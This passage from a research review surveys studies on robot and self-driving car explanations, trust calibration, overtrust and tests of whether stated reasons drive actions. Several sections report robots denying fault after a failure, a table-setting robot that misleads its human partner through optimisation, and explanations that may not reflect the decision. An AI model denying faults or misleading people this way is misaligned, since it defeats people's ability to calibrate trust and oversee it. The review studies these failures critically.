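People's questions also varied with their experience with robots. The 76 people who rated their experience as low asked about details of the task 23% of the time, compared with 16% for the other 24. The more experienced group asked more about possible problems and about how the robot made decisions. A system that gives everyone the same explanation will probably suit one of these groups badly. But only four of the 100 participants had programmed a robot, so the results may not apply to professional operators.

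Remote operators of driverless cars have a harder job because they may be responsible for several vehicles. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a touchscreen interface that lets a remote operator help a stuck car by giving it high-level commands instead of steering it. The researchers tested it with 14 experts. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving automated vehicles a route past roadworks. Its 23 participants guided the vehicles, with up to four requesting help at once. Both studies examine how operators instruct cars, so they don't show whether it would help operators if the car explained why it stopped.

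Evidence from people supervising several robots is also indirect. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested software that gave the operators of a drone team advice, including messages about stuck drones. Operators thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it, an increase of about 10%, but the number they could manage well may differ. The increase was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. Advice about which drone needs attention also doesn't explain why the drone is stuck, though it may be more useful than an explanation to someone supervising several drones.

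### What happened when a car explained its braking

One of the few experiments to measure safety used a driving simulator at Stanford University. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically when it detected a hazard, such as a jaywalker. The students still steered. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

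Drivers who heard only that the car was braking went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. The difference is large, at more than one standard deviation. Among drivers who didn't hear that the car was braking, hearing the reason had no effect.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, and that it left them wondering what the hazard was. They did not test either idea.

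The result gives only limited support for explanations. Of six safety measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, only this one differed significantly, and the difference would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for six comparisons. The result also shows that adding a reason prevented the harm associated with "Car is braking", but not that the full message was safer than silence.

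According to Koo and colleagues, drivers drove most safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but they felt worst about this full message and preferred hearing only the reason. The result about feelings is hard to interpret because the paper's scores run in the opposite direction from the scale it describes. Still, the proposed cause is plausible: drivers who hear the full message have to take in what the car is doing and what is on the road at the same time.

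Every hazard the message mentioned was real, so the experiment can't show how people would drive with a car that sometimes gave a convincing but false reason.

### Predicting what a robot will do next

Researchers can also measure whether an explanation helps by asking people to predict the robot's behaviour afterwards. For *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days. The robot tried to attract passers-by. To choose whom to wave at, it scored people on how close they were, whether they were looking at it and its confidence that it had detected a person. If nobody scored highly enough, it greeted the hall in general.

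To explain a robot's choice, a program changed one factor at a time, as in the fallen cup example, but in a model of the robot's own decision. If the robot would have chosen differently had the person looked away, the program gave the person's gaze as the robot's reason for approaching. The stated factor had therefore affected the decision, at least in the model.

The researchers analysed answers from 92 people who approached the robot. One group read only what the robot had done, another also read the reason, and a third read the reason and what the robot would have done otherwise. Each person then imagined that somebody called Bob was also there and predicted what the robot would do. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

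People who read the reason averaged 0.23, compared with 0.06 for those who read only the decision. Adding a sentence about what the robot would have done otherwise lowered the average to 0.03. Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have overloaded people or strengthened a wrong idea of what the robot was trying to do.

All three averages are low, and they differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The differences were significant in the researchers' regression, but with about 30 people in each group, they would not be in a simple comparison of the averages. The prediction question was also about the factor that the explanation had just mentioned. The experiment offers some evidence that a short, true reason helps people predict a closely related case, but little evidence about whether they understood the robot more generally.

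### A household robot that changes the plan

Sometimes a robot can't do what its user asked, so it does something else. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) studied how people react to these substitutions, which it calls repairs. In one story, a user asks a robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another household member is painting the counter and has told the robot to keep off it. The robot puts the groceries on the table.

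The researchers recruited 162 people online and gave each one of six such stories in four versions. In the first version, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it made the same repair but explained it in increasing detail.

| Robot's response | Responses calling its action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No action, no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
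| Repair, naming the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with reasons for the conflict and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust and satisfaction also differed strongly between versions. After allowing for differences between people, the version accounted for roughly a third of the variation in trust and 40% of the variation in satisfaction. Part of the difference came from the repair, because the version without an explanation also had no repair.

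The last three rows are more informative about explanations, because the robot's action is the same in all of them. People were much more likely to call that action appropriate when they knew the reasons for it. This may be a benefit, since a user who learns about the wet paint can see that the robot has not malfunctioned. But the study did not test whether these users could predict the robot's next repair or notice a bad one.

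Some participants drew conclusions that could cause problems. One decided they could just ask for the groceries to go in the "kitchen" next time, because the robot seemed able to work out what was best. But the explanation showed that the robot could follow a rule about one counter, which is weak evidence that it would choose well elsewhere.

Explanations also reassured people less when a repair was risky. In another story, a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants considered its repairs inappropriate. Lee and colleagues then had 24 people meet a physical robot, eight of them in scenarios that involved safety. Seven of those eight called the risks severe, and five thought the robot should not make repairs by itself in such cases. They wanted a chance to decide beforehand, which even a good explanation afterwards could not give them.

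### Time, attention and interruption

A spoken explanation uses up some of the time the listener has to act. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes about 2.8 seconds and "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 drivers in a simulator had 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice before an automated car stopped driving itself. A driver with four seconds' notice would have just over a second left to act after hearing the longer message.

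Reasoning traces can be far too long to use in this way. The robot arm model described earlier writes about 350 tokens of notes, or perhaps 250 words, before each movement. A person would need about a minute to read them, and by then the robot would have written several more sets. The notes may still help engineers investigate a failure, but an operator watching the arm would need a much shorter version, and shortening the notes adds another step at which the text could stop reflecting the decision.

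Reading explanations also takes time from other work. Suppose a remote operator looks after ten cars, and each needs one minute of help twice an hour, for a total of 20 minutes of work an hour. If the operator also spends 15 seconds reading an explanation each time, the total rises to 25 minutes, and a car is more likely to have to wait while the operator helps another. The explanations are worth having only if they prevent mistakes or shorten the rest of each task by more than 15 seconds.

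*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, points out that speed and accuracy can move in opposite directions. An operator who checks a robot's reason before approving its action takes longer but may prevent more errors. In an experiment that measured only speed, this would look like a failure.

Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, also warn that explanations from large language models can be wordy and disrupt a conversation, especially in a group. They suggest adjusting the detail to the listener and using movement or pictures where these are quicker. Another remedy is to divide the explanation into parts. In the simulated rover experiment described earlier, people judged the rover's actions better when they received each part just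 before it mattered.

### A standard with separate grades for each audience

Bystanders, operators and investigators need different information, so a single score for transparency would not mean much. The draft standard described earlier gives each of its five audiences a separate scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. A delivery robot could therefore score high for accident investigators because it keeps a detailed log, but low for the public. According to Winfield and colleagues, an assessor checks whether a system demonstrably has the property each level requires. Level 1 covers what well-designed machines already offered or could easily add in 2021, while some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research.

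Level 1 for the public requires a machine to look like a machine and to identify itself as one at the start of any interaction. One of the higher levels for users requires it to be able to answer "what would you do if…?" questions. A user might ask a care robot, for example, "What would you do if I fell down?"

Participants in the 2025 study of household robots gave their highest ratings to questions about what a robot would do if something went wrong, so users may care most about a feature that many compliant machines will lack. Level 1 for the public also falls short of what people in New York wanted, because it would tell them that a trash barrel was a robot but not who owned it or why it was there.

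IEEE's *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), or IEEE 7001-2021, is the published version of this draft and remains the current edition. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong in an accident but not why. Standards like this are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and it is unclear whether any regulator has made IEEE 7001 binding.

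### Satisfaction and ability

A car may be able to answer "why did you stop?" without the answer helping anyone supervise it better, and a satisfaction survey can't show whether it helps. In the REX study, 93% of responses called the fullest explanation helpful, but nobody tested what it helped people do. In the Stanford experiment, drivers drove most safely with a message they disliked.

The survey by Wachowiak and colleagues describes two tests of understanding that would apply to a car at a crossing. In the first, an operator who has heard some of the car's explanations is shown a new scene and predicts whether the car will stop. In the second, the operator is shown a scene where the car made a mistake and works out what would have to change for it to act correctly. An operator who finds the explanations sensible but hasn't learned how the car decides should do badly on both.

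Researchers can also measure how well operators supervise a robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes a study in which remote operators watch a simulated robot explore a tunnel and can step in only once. All operators see the same recorded run until they step in. The researchers record when each operator steps in and where they send the robot, then simulate the rest of the mission to find out whether the intervention helped. The study is about operators' expertise, but the same design could test explanations if half the operators received them.

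Such a test would have to count missed failures separately from needless interventions. Suppose a car approaches 100 occupied crossings and will fail to stop at ten of them unless its operator takes over. Without explanations, the operator takes over at eight of those ten, and also at ten crossings where the car would have stopped, so 88 of the 100 decisions are right. With explanations, the operator takes over at only five of the ten, but takes over needlessly at only two others, so 93 decisions are right. The operator would probably prefer the explanations, but the car now drives through five occupied crossings instead of two.

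## When do explanations make people trust a robot too much?

People can trust a robot too much even when it explains nothing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 volunteers to a room, but it guided half of them badly. The robot, steered by a hidden operator, took some people into the wrong room or round in circles, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot when it offered a way out. In a smaller follow-up test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in.

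The robot gave no reasons for its directions, so explanations can't have caused people to follow it. Trust may not have been the cause either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' suggestion that people may have guessed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Only mistakes during the emergency itself put people off, and even then some followed the robot.

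In a later experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. People were again ready to follow, and about 95% of the 112 participants did. Following a robot to a real exit isn't necessarily overtrust, but people this willing to follow would probably also follow a robot that was wrong.

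### Calibration and inflation

An explanation that raises trust may still be useful, because people also trust good robots too little. It has calibrated trust, rather than just inflated it, if it helps people rely on the robot when the robot is right and not when it is wrong.

The first two rows below come from the example at the end of the previous section, in which a car will fail to stop at ten of 100 occupied crossings unless its operator takes over. The last two rows show different effects an explanation could have.

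| Explanation | Operator relies on the car when it will stop | Operator relies on the car when it won't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 20% |
| Inflates trust | 98% | 50% |
| Calibrates trust | 98% | 10% |
| Lowers trust across the board | 67% | 10% |

Without explanations, the operator leaves the car alone at 82 of the 100 crossings. That rises to 93 with the inflating explanation and 89 with the calibrating one, so a study that measured only overall reliance would find an increase in both cases. A trust questionnaire probably wouldn't distinguish them either. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that explanations should align trust with what a robot can do, not raise it, and recommend measuring reliance alongside rated trust. That helps only if the robot is sometimes wrong during the experiment and researchers record reliance separately for when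 it is right and when it is wrong. Most experiments on explanations and trust report only one of these measurements or neither.

### A display that raises trust

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps. One part of its software had learned which sequences of steps (grasp, push, twist, pull) tend to open a bottle. Another predicted the next step from the forces on the robot's gripper. The two parts together opened bottles more often than either did alone. Neither part was significantly better overall, but the one that used forces did better on the bottle with the most complex cap.

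The researchers then showed 150 people, in five groups, videos of one successful and one failed attempt to open the same bottle. One group saw only the robot. Each of the other four groups also saw a different explanation, which was a live display of the planned steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a short written summary at the end. Everyone rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle, from 0 to 100. They then watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted each next step from a list of eight.

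Edmonds and colleagues report that mean trust was 71.7 with no explanation, 75.7 with the forces displayed, 81.9 with the planned steps and 82.6 with both. Showing the forces therefore did little for trust, although the robot needed them most on the hardest bottle. The researchers conclude that the parts of a system that best foster trust need not be the parts that best do the task, but the evidence is suggestive at most. The planned steps raised trust significantly above the baseline and the forces did not, but trust did not differ significantly between these two displays. The combination also performed best at opening bottles and had the highest mean trust.

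Still, every group had watched the same success and the same failure, so the extra ten or so points of trust came from the display, not the robot's record. The experiment can't show whether the robot deserved that trust, because nobody had to rely on it. People who had seen the planned steps were also better at predicting what the robot would do, getting 64% of its next steps right, compared with 48% for those who had seen no explanation. Those who had read the written summary got 59% right, but their trust was 70.1, slightly below the baseline. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, which seems wrong, because someone who correctly predicts that a robot will fumble a bottle cap has no reason to trust it to open the bottle.

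### Reasons with nothing in them

If a display can raise trust without any change in the robot, an empty reason might raise trust too. In a 1978 psychology experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people often complied with a request that only sounded as if it had a reason. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with a robot in a simulated office in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*.

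Each participant followed the robot to a meeting room, and on the way it led them in a figure of eight around some cubicles. Then an alarm went off. A crowd of animated people ran to the left, while the robot pointed right, towards an exit that was equally far away. The robot displayed one of four messages, and about 60 people saw each one. The figure for no message comes from an earlier experiment with the same set-up, in which 78% of people went with the crowd.

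| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9% |
| A request to follow it | 22.0% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

The empty reason, "because I am a robot", more than doubled the share of people who followed compared with no message, but the difference was not statistically significant. It added only three percentage points over the plain request, which is the fairer comparison. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that any reason, even an empty one, makes people more likely to follow.

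The reason that did work, "Because I know the closest exit", is more worrying. It doubled the share of people who followed the robot compared with the plain request, a significant difference. But the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. Although people couldn't see either exit to check, they had reason to doubt that the robot knew the way, because it had just taken a pointlessly long route to the meeting room. Following it did not put them at a disadvantage in this simulation, but there is no sign that they would have behaved differently if its exit had been further away.

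In a second experiment, the researchers lengthened the message with details about the robot's training and camera. The longer message persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an older experiment that comes close to filling in both columns of the calibration table. People searched the buildings of a simulated town with a robot that scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. They then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation and had to restart the search.

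For half of the conditions the robot was always right. In the others it had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally reported that a dangerous building was safe. The researchers combined each robot with one of four kinds of report:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with readings from the chemical sensor and the camera
- the verdict with those two readings and what the microphone had picked up
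- the verdict with a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment"

Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was perfect. When it was faulty, people who received only its verdict made the correct choice 71.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for those who also received its confidence figure. Giving people three sensor readings worked nearly as well (87.0%), but giving them two did not help significantly (74.0%). The robot could accurately report that its camera had found no gunmen, but people couldn't tell from this whether the camera had missed them. The third reading, from a microphone, gave them a way to check.

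Going by the trust ratings alone, the confidence figure seems to have inflated people's trust in the faulty robot. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust in its ability averaged 4.31 in the group given only the verdict and 6.15 in the group also given the confidence figure, even though the camera was just as faulty in both. The second rating was close to the perfect robot's average of 6.46.

The record of what people did points the other way. A correct decision is one in which the person either followed right advice or overruled wrong advice. The decisions that followed the robot include right advice followed and wrong advice followed. Subtracting one total from the other removes the right advice:

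correct − followed = wrong advice overruled − wrong advice followed

Each term is a percentage of all decisions. People who received only the verdict followed the robot in 74.2% of decisions. Their result is 71.9 − 74.2 = −2.3, so they followed wrong advice slightly more often than they overruled it. With the confidence figure, the result is 91.9 − 84.6 = +7.3, so people overruled wrong advice more often than not.

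If the faulty robot was wrong in 20% of cases in both groups, people who received only its verdict followed 79% of its right advice and 56% of its wrong advice. People who also received the confidence figure followed 98% of the right advice and 32% of the wrong advice. A different error rate would change these percentages, but as long as it was the same in both groups, people with the confidence figure followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often, so their trust was better calibrated. The high trust ratings make sense if people were rating the robot together with its warnings, since a robot that signals when it may be wrong is a better partner than one that doesn't.

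The result has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues left out 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more careful than average. Also, people who received the confidence figure rated their understanding of the robot's decisions at 5.51, compared with 3.66 for those without it. Although they knew when to doubt the robot, the percentage didn't show them how it made decisions or that its camera was broken.

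### Explanations that are visibly wrong

A self-driving car's explanation can be wrong even when its driving is fine. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person watched nine scenes, each with three different explanations. In one scene, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second named a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third also got the action wrong, with the car announcing that it was merging to the right while it slowed down.

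| Explanation | Would rely on the car here | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Satisfaction with explanation (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 36.5% | 5.16 | 6.38 |
| Wrong reason | 24.3% | 3.68 | 3.13 |
| Wrong action and reason | 16.0% | 2.84 | 2.20 |

People's opinion of the driving fell by almost half, although the driving never changed. It fell further when the wrongly described action would have caused a crash. Participants only said what they would do and had no chance to take control. Seeing three versions of one scene probably also made the errors stand out.

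The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it may have been sensible. If a car's explanation mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the car may make worse mistakes at the next junction, but this follows only if the explanation comes from the same perception that guides the car. If a separate program writes the explanation, its errors reveal little about the driving, and passengers who lose confidence are trusting the car too little. Passengers cannot tell which kind of explanation they are getting.

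A developer could raise confidence in the driving by more than two points out of ten by replacing the worst explanation with the accurate one, without changing the car. Passengers noticed these errors because they could see the pedestrian. They couldn't have known that a reason was false if it fitted the scene but had nothing to do with the braking. The car never drove badly in this experiment, so the results fill in only the first column of the calibration table and don't show whether a convincing explanation would have kept people from taking over when they needed to.

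### Displays for pedestrians

Pedestrians have little time to read, so designers have put lights, symbols and short texts on the outside of self-driving cars to show whether the car will yield. *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior* (Holländer, Colley and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of such displays in virtual reality. The researchers report that pedestrians decided significantly faster whether to cross when the car had a display, and they think displays could also make people more comfortable around these cars.

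A faster decision helps a pedestrian only if the display is right. *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) describes another virtual-reality experiment, in which 18 people took part and one group saw displays that sometimes gave wrong information. Trust and perceived safety dropped sharply after an error but soon recovered, and crossing behaviour followed the same pattern. People had no evidence that anyone had repaired the display, so trusting it again could put them in danger. Malfunctions also gave people a reason to ignore the display, so a fault can make a display less useful without reliably protecting people from the next error.

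*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020) measured how many people step into the road when a display is wrong. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator, in front of a car whose light band signalled when it would yield. For some people the light came on before the car began to brake, and for others afterwards. An early signal led people to start crossing earlier. The first time the display failed, 35% of the people in these two groups walked onto the road. Perceived risk then rose steeply and trust fell.

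The study defines misuse as entering the road by uncritically following the display, and concludes that people may rely too much on the display and too little on the car's movement. The movement is the better guide, because braking is part of the car's decision, while the display's light is a separate signal that can fail on its own. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* found no significant difference in misuse between people who had learned to expect the light before braking and those who had learned to expect it afterwards. Some people evidently stopped checking whether the car was slowing once they had learned to watch the light, so tying the light to the brakes may not prevent misuse.

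### Excuses, apologies and denials

Explanations after a failure are meant to restore people's trust. Researchers call this trust repair, and they usually count it as a success when trust goes back up, whether or not the robot has improved.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 16 people who worked with simulated delivery robots in a hospital. In each of 60 trials, a person either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, and also did a counting task. A robot working alone succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave one of four kinds of message. A short explanation might be that it had mixed up the room numbers. A long one might be that its cameras had been smudged and a member of staff had cleaned them. The other two kinds were an apology with a promise not to repeat the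 mistake, and a denial, such as "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery."

The researchers assumed that a person's trust is either high or low at any moment, and used people's choices to estimate how likely it was to change after each event. People with high trust sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and on 91% of complex ones, while people with low trust did so about half the time.

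| Message after a failure | Probability that high trust stays high | Probability that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was therefore the best of the four messages at keeping trust, but it didn't help restore it. A successful delivery did more to restore low trust (0.21) than any message did. The study had only 16 participants, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. Every failure came with a message, so the study can't show whether any message worked better than none.

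The scoring suggests that this trust was too high to begin with. People gained 50 points when the robot delivered successfully on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they steered it. Sending the robot alone was therefore worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half of what people earned by steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. The score doesn't count the effort of steering, but on points alone, a message that kept trust high led people to keep making the worse choice. The promises were also empty, since the robots' success rate stayed at 75% however often somebody "cleaned the lens".

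A robot's denial of fault preserves trust because a person who believes it doesn't count the failure against the robot. Suppose a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be good, succeeding 90% of the time, or poor, succeeding 60% of the time. After one failure, the chance that it is good should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If the robot blames the failure on the patient's absence and the person believes it, the chance stays at 50%. That is correct if the patient really was absent, but if the patient was there, the person has dismissed the only evidence that would have warned them, and will do so again after the next failure. Trust is equally high in both cases, so measuring it can't show whether the denial was true.

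Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift the blame from a robot that was at fault. But a designer who tests many messages and keeps whichever preserves trust best will tend to choose denials, whether or not they are true. Bai and Chen similarly found that when a robot departed from a person's directions, blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting to a lapse of integrity repaired it worst.

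A robot could also mislead people without being programmed to. The false corrections to a person's picture of the task discussed earlier were programmed deliberately, but *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes misleading behaviour that results from ordinary optimisation. A robot and a person are setting a table, and each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot is programmed only to score well. If it plans as though the person knows that carrying plates is easy for it, it brings all four. If it plans for a person who takes its actions at face value, it brings one and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. This raises the robot's score from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers the person's from 4 to 2.

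### A robot that refuses

Sometimes a robot disappoints people by making the right decision. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 38 people fought fires in a building with a robot. Halfway through, the robot did not come when they called. Half of the players read the message "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building, which was true in the game, though players couldn't see it. In both versions, the robot returned after 30 seconds.

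After the robot refused, trust, rated from 1 to 10, immediately dropped from about 8 to 4.26 among people who weren't given a reason and to 4.74 among those who were. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and to 7.89 with it, almost its earlier level. The reason didn't soften the initial disappointment, but it seems to have changed how people interpreted the refusal afterwards. People who had read the reason also rated the robot's integrity higher than before, while the others rated it lower.

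Here the robot deserved to regain the players' trust, because it had good reason to refuse. But the players could not check that reason, so the robot might have regained their trust just as well by inventing an evacuee. They also had to use the robot for some fires whatever they thought of it, so their ratings are weak evidence of reliance. Some of the difference may also have come from tone, since "I'm busy" is rather curt.

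A robot can regain some trust by apologising, without explaining why it failed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on building tasks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in a task where the robot gathered information. Most of the gain was in their answers to questions about how the robot communicated and interacted, while confidence in its competence recovered only partly. People seem to have judged the robot's communication somewhat separately from its ability, which a single trust score would have hidden.

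### Disclosing limits and uncertainty

Explanations can also prevent overtrust by telling people what a robot can't do. Sanneman and Shah suggest that a factory robot could tell the people it works with that it can lift 10 kilograms but can't sense whether someone is in its workspace, or that it places items correctly 90% of the time. They add that a robot may be better at its task than at explaining it, so people also need to know how good its explanations are.

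Drivers do seem to use such information. In *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), drivers trusted an automated car less after a malfunction or a request to take over, but their trust recovered as the car drove without errors. Drivers who had received transparent information about the system beforehand did not show this drop, probably because they already expected some failures. But successfully denying a malfunction can also keep trust steady. One can distinguish the two cases by checking whether drivers who know about a limit watch the road more closely where it applies.

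Questionnaires may miss changes in trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave people a second task while they supervised a robot and measured trust from their behaviour. Explanations affected trust at first, but the effect faded over several trials as people saw more of what the robot did. Their survey answers did not reveal how their trust had changed. In a small experiment reported in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had a robot disclose its limits during a guessing game, then behave badly and apologise. Rated trust fell after the bad behaviour and rose again after the apology, but all 14 people in the analysis went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the disclosure can't be separated from the effects of the other stages.

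The best evidence that disclosure works still comes from the scouting robot. Showing people its confidence figure led them to overrule more of its wrong advice. This helped because the robot's other sensors worked. When the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the evidence conflicted and the robot's confidence fell.

A robot will report a misleading confidence figure if its camera is faulty and it has no way to detect the fault. Suppose 30% of buildings contain gunmen and the camera never raises a false alarm. If a working camera misses 5% of gunmen, a building where it detects none is safe with a probability of 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05), or 98%. If a faulty camera misses 60% of them, the probability is only 80%. A robot that still uses the 5% miss rate will report 98% confidence, even though one in five of the buildings where it detects no gunman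 contains one. Someone who trusts that figure is less likely to put on protective gear than someone who received no figure.

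## How can one test whether a stated reason produced the action?

People who hear a robot's reason usually can't check whether it produced the action, but researchers with a copy of the model can test it. They can do this with an intervention, in which they change one input or one step of the model's written reasoning, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the action changes.

Scoring the text and the driving separately cannot show whether the stated reason produced the action. Suppose a car has two unconnected programs that receive the same camera images, one that writes a commentary and one that drives. When someone steps onto a crossing, the first writes that the car will slow down for a pedestrian, and the second slows the car. Both programs score well, and the commentary matches the driving because both programs responded to the pedestrian. But switching off the commentary would not change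 how the car drives.

How well a model explains a scene also seems to be a poor guide to how well it drives through it. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving models and three general-purpose ones which objects in a scene were affecting the car, and what would happen if those objects changed. Some questions also came with a reference path through the changed scene. Across models, accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with the accuracy of the models' paths. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation. It also compares different models, so it can't show whether any one model's path depends on its own text.

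Another approach is to compare a model trained to write reasons with one trained to drive without them. Manalu and colleagues discuss a study of this kind, by Song and colleagues, in which the model still planned well without written reasoning. They point out that this tests whether learning to write reasons improves driving. It does not show whether a trained model would have driven differently in a given scene if it had written a different reason.

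### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues give a precise version of what such a test would have to establish. They divide the text into three steps: a description of the scene (*z*<sub>1</sub>), a justification for a move (*z*<sub>2</sub>) and the name of a manoeuvre (*z*<sub>3</sub>). In a perfectly faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → path

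Now suppose that researchers overwrite step *k* with some other text, *z*′. The model is mechanistically faithful if

P(*a* | do(*z*<sub>k</sub> = *z*′), *o*, earlier steps) = average of P(*a* | *z*<sub>3</sub>) over the steps that would follow from *z*′

The "do" marks a step that somebody imposed. The left side describes how the model acts after the change, when it can still use the camera images *o* and its earlier steps. The right side describes how it would act if it continued from the new text alone. If the two are equal, the images can affect the action only through the text. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must then produce a right turn, even if the images would have led the model to stay in its lane.

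No car could fully meet this definition, because the text never contains everything the car needs to drive. Practical tests require only that changing a step changes the action in the way the new step implies. Tang and colleagues add that researchers should look for the change at the level of detail the text uses. A sentence about yielding should make the car yield, but it doesn't determine the exact points along the car's path.

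Behavioural consistency is easier to check, because it needs only the outputs that the model has already produced. Foutter and colleagues compare five pairs:

*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*<sub>1</sub>) · *R*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) · *R*(*z*<sub>2</sub>, *z*<sub>3</sub>) · *R*(*z*<sub>3</sub>, *a*) · *R*(*z*<sub>2</sub>, *a*)

Each *R* is 1 if the two items agree and 0 if they don't, so a single mismatch makes the whole product 0. This standard is demanding, since even if each pair agreed 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of traces would pass. The last pair compares the justification directly with the path, so a car fails if it carries out a manoeuvre that its justification doesn't support.

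Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient, since the two unconnected programs would pass all five checks whenever both worked well. The proof that it is necessary relies on a questionable assumption, that a step which depends on the previous one will also fit its meaning. A model could have learned to brake whenever a certain word appears, whatever the word means, and its path would then depend on its text without agreeing with it.

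### Comparing the words with the path

The simplest consistency check compares the direction given in a model's text, left or right, with the side on which the car's path ends. Manalu and colleagues ran this check on scenes where the text gave a clear direction, and they call the share of matches the directional follow-through rate. If left and right were equally common, a model whose words had no connection with its steering would score about 50%, and two of the models they tested scored close to that.

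However, a bend in the road can produce a false mismatch between the text and the car's movement. In the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo 1.5 plans ahead, a car at 36 kilometres an hour travels 64 metres. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres, it ends up about 10 metres to the right of the line it started on. If the text reads "nudge left" and the car moves a metre to the left within the bend, it still finishes about 9 metres to the right of that line.

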